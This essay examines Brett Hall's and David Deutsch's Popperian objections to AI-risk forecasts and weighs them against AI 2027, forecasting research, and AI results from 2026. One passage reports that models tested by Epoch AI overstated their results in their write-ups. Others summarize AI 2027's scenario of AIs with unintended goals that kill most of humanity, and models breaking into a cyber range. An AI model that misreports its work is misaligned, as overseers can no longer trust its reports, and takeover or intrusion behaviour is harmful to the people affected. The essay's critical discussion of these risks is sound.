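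The argument works just as well against optimists, as Deutsch admits. Walker asked him about a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* on people achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch said that if he had written that people will solve the problem within some number of years, that was a prophecy and he shouldn't have put it that way. Anyone who is sure that people will learn to control advanced AI before it does serious harm must be making a prophecy too.

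### The Bayesian replies

Shapira has debated this on *Doom Debates* with Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast *Increments* and share Hall's Popperian premises. Neither is hostile to the mathematics. Chugg is doing a doctorate in statistics and machine learning, and Masrani did his in a Bayesian machine learning lab. In *Bayesian Statistics vs. Epistemology*, Masrani separates Bayesian statistics from Bayesian epistemology, much as Hall does, and says that the philosophical problems with the epistemology don't necessarily undermine the statistics.

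When Shapira asked for their P(doom), Chugg said his figure would vary wildly from day to day and that he wouldn't bet on it. Masrani refuses on principle to put numbers on his beliefs, but volunteered that he places AI doom in the same category as the Rapture. He wouldn't even say whether the chance of humanity's collapse within a century, from any cause, was above one in a million.

Shapira then tried asking without numbers. He said he feels as if humanity is walking across a rickety bridge, and asked whether the bridge felt rickety or solid to them. Masrani said it felt solid, but when asked about the worst evening of the Cuban Missile Crisis, he said he wouldn't have called it solid then.

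Masrani evidently has a degree of confidence that goes up and down with the news, which seems to be a real concession. He replied that a subjective sense isn't a probability, and that numbers invite people to compare things they shouldn't. As an example, Chugg noted that astronomers have counts of asteroids and a physical theory of how they move, but nobody has anything like that for wars between great powers. If someone writes "1%" next to both, the figures look equally solid.

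Bayesians also have an argument from betting. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if doom comes, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, has spent $1.20 and will get back exactly a dollar whatever happens. Anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be offered bets that guarantee a loss in this way. But the argument only shows that a person's probabilities should be consistent with each other. A P(doom) of 1% with a 99% chance of survival is consistent, and so is 50% with 50%. The argument also has little force against people who decline to quote prices, and nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humanity dies out.

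A better reply is that some forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They have achieved this over hundreds of questions about politics and economics. Those questions are about one-off events, many of which depend on what people learn and decide. Hall's two arguments therefore suggest that these forecasters' probabilities should be worthless, but they aren't. When Walker brought up Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, Deutsch said he wasn't familiar with it, and they moved on.

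However, a good record of forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records, estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median expert said 3.9% and the median superforecaster 0.38%, according to the report as quoted in a reader's comment at The Studies Show. The two groups' forecasts barely converged over the tournament. A tenfold gap that persists after so much discussion is roughly what you'd expect if the forecasts depended mostly on priors.

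Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defends the exercise on practical grounds. He told 80,000 Hours, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that disagreements in policy debates are much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities. This seems right even if the estimates are poor. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that one thinks it is ten times as likely as the other does. A government also has to decide how much to spend on safety without waiting for a theory of AGI. If it spends nothing, it is treating the risk as negligible, even if it never states a probability.

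### Deciding without probabilities

Hall doesn't think people should ignore risk. In his notes for ToKCast episode 111, he says that caring about reality, and not just about useful instruments, is especially important in risk assessment. He returned to the subject in June 2024 in episode 209, "Rational Decision Making", which covers rational choice theory, Bayesianism, and what he considers good and bad ideas about both. The next month he released his opening keynote to a conference in Auckland on making decisions under pressure, where the audience included people from militaries, government and business.

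Hall recommends finding and removing errors instead of weighing probabilities. He told Naval about "the poverty of compromise". If one person wants policy X and another wants Y, they may settle on Z, somewhere in between. When Z fails, neither learns anything, because neither thought it was the best idea. He also judges democracies by how easily people can remove bad policies and rulers without violence. For AI, this would presumably favor rules that have clear reasoning behind them and that a government can drop when they go wrong.

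Deutsch gives more detail about what to do instead of calculating probabilities. He told Walker that he won't step in front of traffic on the motorway, because it looks as though the next car would crush him. It might all be a hologram, but he thinks it's irrational to base a decision on a possibility that is obviously a bad explanation. He also says that before jurors find someone guilty beyond reasonable doubt, they should consider every explanation they can think of that clears the defendant and find all of them bad, rather than compare a probability with a threshold.

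This approach can take very serious risks into account. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and Walker asked whether we should use figures like that to set priorities. Deutsch answered, "Basically, absolutely not," though he thought many of Ord's arguments and proposals were good. He made an exception for asteroids from the asteroid belt, where good explanations yield a probability. He said nobody can estimate one for objects from further out. He still wants people to learn how to build a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships to fend them off, because he can explain how such an object could reach us and why we couldn't stop it. Someone could argue for AI safety research in the same way without mentioning a P(doom).

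It's harder to see how anyone could use the method to decide how much to spend on protection. Most homeowners buy insurance even though their best explanation of the coming year is that the house won't burn down. Deutsch could say that probabilities are legitimate here because insurers know how often houses burn. There are no such figures for AI, and people still have to decide how much protection to buy.

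Deutsch's answer is to create knowledge faster. Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where sooner or later someone draws a black one that destroys civilization. Deutsch told Walker that each white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge makes people more resilient, and that too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed a civilization. But trial and error works only if someone survives the errors, and whether anyone would survive is what is in dispute.

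## How has Hall answered those who warn of AI risk, and how do his answers fare in 2026?

Hall's best-documented answers are one-sided responses to what others have said or written. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, he took questions from Twitter and YouTube in a livestream. According to ToKCast, he spent roughly the first 20 of its 94 minutes on a question about "The Trouble with AI", Sam Harris's podcast with Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus. Russell fears machines that pursue the wrong goals too competently. Marcus has long argued that language models are unreliable and a poor route to general intelligence, and Hall agrees with him on the second point.

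His longest answer is a five-part reaction to AI 2027, which he finished in May 2025 with episode 241. He objects that the scenario prophesies the growth of knowledge, that language models recombine text and are not a path to AGI, and that the policies its authors favor would protect the companies already in the lead. The former believer in AI doom who found Hall through Deutsch has written an approving summary of this case that uses many of Hall's examples.

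### What happens in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and two others.

In March 2027 OpenBrain gets a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's programming about 30 times as fast and far more cheaply. Hundreds of thousands of copies help to build better AIs, which then do more of the research. By September the newest model is better at AI research than any person, and it has goals its makers didn't intend. The company finds evidence of this, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, it slows down and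 goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a small committee ends up with enormous power.

The story reached a large audience. 80,000 Hours made a video summary called *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. Patel interviewed Alexander and Kokotajlo for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AI 2027* and wrote that he "came in skeptical" but learned a tremendous amount by raising his objections with them.

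### Is the scenario a prophecy?

Hall's first objection applies Popper's argument that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. An admirer of his adds that saying the prediction might be wrong only about the timeline doesn't answer this objection, because it still assumes the outcome is inevitable.

This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks only the date of extinction is in doubt, but "AI 2027" has two endings, so it doesn't treat extinction as inevitable. It also doesn't claim to know which algorithms OpenBrain's agents will discover, only that they will discover useful ones quickly. Hall sometimes makes such forecasts himself. In February 2023 he recorded a message to the people of the year 3025, and in his notes for ToKCast he assumes that "they should know everything we know and far, far more". He expects knowledge to have grown, though he doesn't know what they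 will have discovered.

The speed is easier to attack. The authors' timeline model uses an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then the total for all later doublings, however many there are, is:

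4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years. This follows from the assumption about 10% and could not be inferred from a few years of data. The argument for the assumption is that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from an hour to a day takes many. That is an explanation, so Hall would have something to criticize besides the graph. One critic went through the model's code in detail, and Lifland said he would make several changes in response, which fits Popper's view that knowledge grows when people find errors in published guesses. "When do time horizons go infinite?" is still one of the topics in AXRP's *50* (2026), a long interview with Lifland.

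Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, also calls the story speculation, but his complaint is almost the opposite of Hall's. He faults *AI 2027* for describing no other scenarios and not estimating how likely those would be. He cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a politically active woman called Linda. Most people judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding vivid details to a story makes it less probable, even though people find it more believable. Hall can't use this argument without accepting that one-off events have probabilities.

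Hall also brings in "What 2026 looks like", a post Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. The post is evidence against the view that such forecasts are worthless. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo correctly expected a boom in chatbots, training runs costing over $100 million, and American controls on chip exports. He was wrong to put expert-level play at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, since Meta had a program playing at about that level in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which hasn't happened in the way he described. His record is mixed but much better than guessing, even though he didn't know the discoveries that would make the chatbots good.

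In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI progress a lot. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

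Hall could say that a date which moves this far shows how little anyone knew. But the main reason given for moving it is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, which is the mechanism the whole story depends on. Others have changed their minds at a similar pace. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin reviewed the evidence for acceleration in 2026 and found it less decisive than it first looks, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

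### Do language models only recombine text?

The forecast would fail if Hall were right that language models cannot lead to AGI. His admirer compares the hope that minds will appear in bigger models to the old belief that maggots appear spontaneously in meat. Darwin didn't derive evolution from measurements of beaks, and if exposure to data could produce creativity, we would already have a method for producing Einsteins.

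The last point would count against people too, because there's no method for producing Einsteins from them either. Thousands of physicists had read roughly what Einstein had read and didn't find relativity, yet Hall counts them all as universal explainers.

AI 2027 depends on making models bigger, but also on AIs inventing better ways to train their successors. Hall's objection is much stronger against the second part, because if inventing a training method takes a new explanation and language models can't create any, OpenBrain's research never speeds up as the scenario describes.

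Epoch AI, a research group, tested something close to this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

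This is good evidence for Hall, because even with all those experiments to learn from, the models fell far short of what people had already found. It doesn't show that they always will. Most people would fail the same test, and a score of 15% fits a little awkwardly with his view that creativity is all-or-nothing.

Evidence from mathematics counts against Hall. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The article also reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent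 Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the two months before could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, Hall could say that people had the idea and the agents worked out the details.

He would find that harder to say about VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, both with versions for the proof checker Lean. The theorem compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each formula combines over two quintillion such products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes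 a few thousand steps. The AIs proved that the permanent has no shortcut of this kind. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, however they are arranged.

### Is a proof an explanation?

Only some proofs explain why their result is true. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time establishes that the total is 5,050 but gives little insight. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on explains the total, because it shows that there are 50 pairs that each add up to 101. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colors are enough for any map, they used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians complained that the proof didn't show them why the result was true.

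So Hall could accept the new theorems and deny that the AIs explained anything. Lean checks only whether each step follows, so a proof can pass without anyone learning why the theorem is true. He could also draw on Deutsch, who holds that biological evolution creates knowledge, such as how to build an eye, without creating explanations. Perhaps the AIs produce proofs in a similar way, by making many guesses and keeping those that pass.

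But this reply is incompatible with the claim that language models only recombine what is in their training text, unless "recombine" just means putting old symbols in a new order, which Einstein also did in his papers. The proofs weren't in the data, and Hall, as a Popperian, thinks nobody can derive new knowledge from data anyway. Something must have made good guesses, because there are so many possible proofs that 10,000 agents guessing blindly for 88 hours would not have found them.

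The reply also does little to weaken AI 2027. A company can test a new training method by running it, much as Lean can check a proof. If AIs can find methods that pass, the research speeds up whether or not Deutsch would call their ideas explanations. The Epoch result suggests that the models tested weren't yet good at this, but that concerns how well they perform, not whether they are people.

### What would show that Hall is wrong?

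According to *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, Hall said in a video about Michael Levin that "Only human beings have explanatory creativity" and added that he couldn't prove it. In the comments under the video, the critic who wrote the essay asked him what would show that some other system had it. Hall first replied that he didn't mean only humans could be universal explainers. He later wrote that good scientific explanations need to be falsifiable, but that "it's a grave error to demand it in morality or philosophy".

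Hall is right, as Popper also thought, that people can criticize a philosophical theory by showing that it contradicts itself or fails to solve its problem. But whether a particular kind of machine will ever create an explanation is a question about what machines do. If a model produced a theory as good as Darwin's, Hall could call it mimicry, and the critic objects that no independent test would distinguish that mimicry from actually creating an explanation.

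Some of the critic's other points are weaker. The essay compares Hall's view to intelligent design, on the grounds that both posit something special where ordinary processes seem inadequate. Hall doesn't do that, because he thinks creativity is a program that an ordinary computer could run, though nobody has written it yet. The critic would instead draw the line at systems that keep regenerating the conditions for their own existence, as a living cell does and a clock doesn't. A bacterium passes that test, so the test does little to identify who can explain things.

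Hall hinted at his own test for AGI when he remarked that a chatbot that refused to chat might be one. Chatbots now refuse requests every day, but mostly because companies train them to, so a refusal alone can't show whether a chatbot is an AGI.

A larger version of Epoch's experiment would be a fairer test. Someone could withhold a major scientific discovery from a model's training data and see whether the model finds it, identifies the problem it solves, and explains why the rival theories fail. If the model also defended the theory against new objections, Hall would have to either accept that a language model can create explanations or say what was missing. The proofs of 2026 don't go that far, but they make it much riskier to bet that no model will.

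### Danger without personhood

Even if Hall is right that no language model will ever be a person, one could still be dangerous. Smallpox can't create explanations, and it killed hundreds of millions of people.

The Deep Dish usefully distinguishes between intelligence, agency and creativity in Deutsch's sense. A pocket calculator solves problems that few people could solve in their heads, but it doesn't act on its own behalf. An amoeba does, though it has almost no intelligence. The case for doom requires a system with a lot of both intelligence and agency. How much creativity the system would need is an open question.

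In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that both OpenAI models broke into the range without help in every run they completed. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. This one imitated a well-protected company, and its builders hadn't planted any way in. The models did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had never succeeded.

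The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than they should have had. So a real company with an alert security team might do better. Being able to break into a company is also far from being able to kill everyone. Still, an AI that took down a hospital's systems would do harm even if it wasn't a universal explainer.

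The natural answer from Hall's premises is that a program that isn't a person is a tool, so the danger comes from the people who use it. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses first. That is a sensible answer to criminals who use chatbots, and it may work if defenders are quick enough. It's less convincing for a system that pursues a badly specified goal for days with nobody watching.

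It also takes away one of Hall's main reassurances. He thinks an AGI wouldn't turn the world into paperclips because it would be a person, and a person can question any goal. If language models aren't people, he can't expect them to question theirs. He needs to show instead that a system without creativity could never be capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and each result like the institute's makes that harder to believe.

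### Regulation and motives

Hall's third objection is about who gains from the fear. His admirer says AI 2027 proposes slowing AI down, a universal basic income and a move towards unified global governance, and that such rules protect incumbents. A company with thousands of employees can afford lawyers and safety audits that would bankrupt a start-up, so regulation can leave the largest companies with fewer competitors, whatever its purpose.

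This fits Hall's wider politics. In December 2022 he spent an episode refuting, paragraph by paragraph, a comment article in *Nature* that defended degrowth, the idea that rich economies should stop trying to grow. In his notes for ToKCast, he wrote that "the brakes are presently on the economies of the world" because people wrongly believe that rapid progress is bad. He called the article dangerous to life, livelihood and liberty.

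The worry about incumbents is reasonable, but it applies to some rules much more than others. A costly license for anyone who trains a model would protect the leaders. *AI 2027*, however, says it doesn't endorse many of the choices even in its happier ending. In the same team's later scenario, which Kokotajlo discussed on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*, the United States and China make AI research extremely transparent so that neither feels it has to race. That would oblige the leading companies to reveal much of what keeps them ahead, so it would be unlikely to protect them. Hall could still object that such a scheme would need a lot of government power, and that governments rarely give power back.

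Hall's admirer says that Hall also attributes cynical motives to the authors, and rejects this part of the series. The admirer once sincerely held their views and thinks it unfair to assume that others don't. Kokotajlo's history is evidence against the charge, since someone who wanted to profit from protecting OpenAI could have stayed there. He resigned in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, which, as the Dwarkesh Podcast notes, meant risking millions in equity.

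The charge also fits poorly with Hall's own philosophy. He devoted a series of episodes to a lecture in which Popper argues that no source of knowledge has authority, so we should judge an idea by whether it survives criticism, not by who had it. In his notes to the fourth part, Hall writes that since humans make errors, we should "stand ready to forgive others around us".
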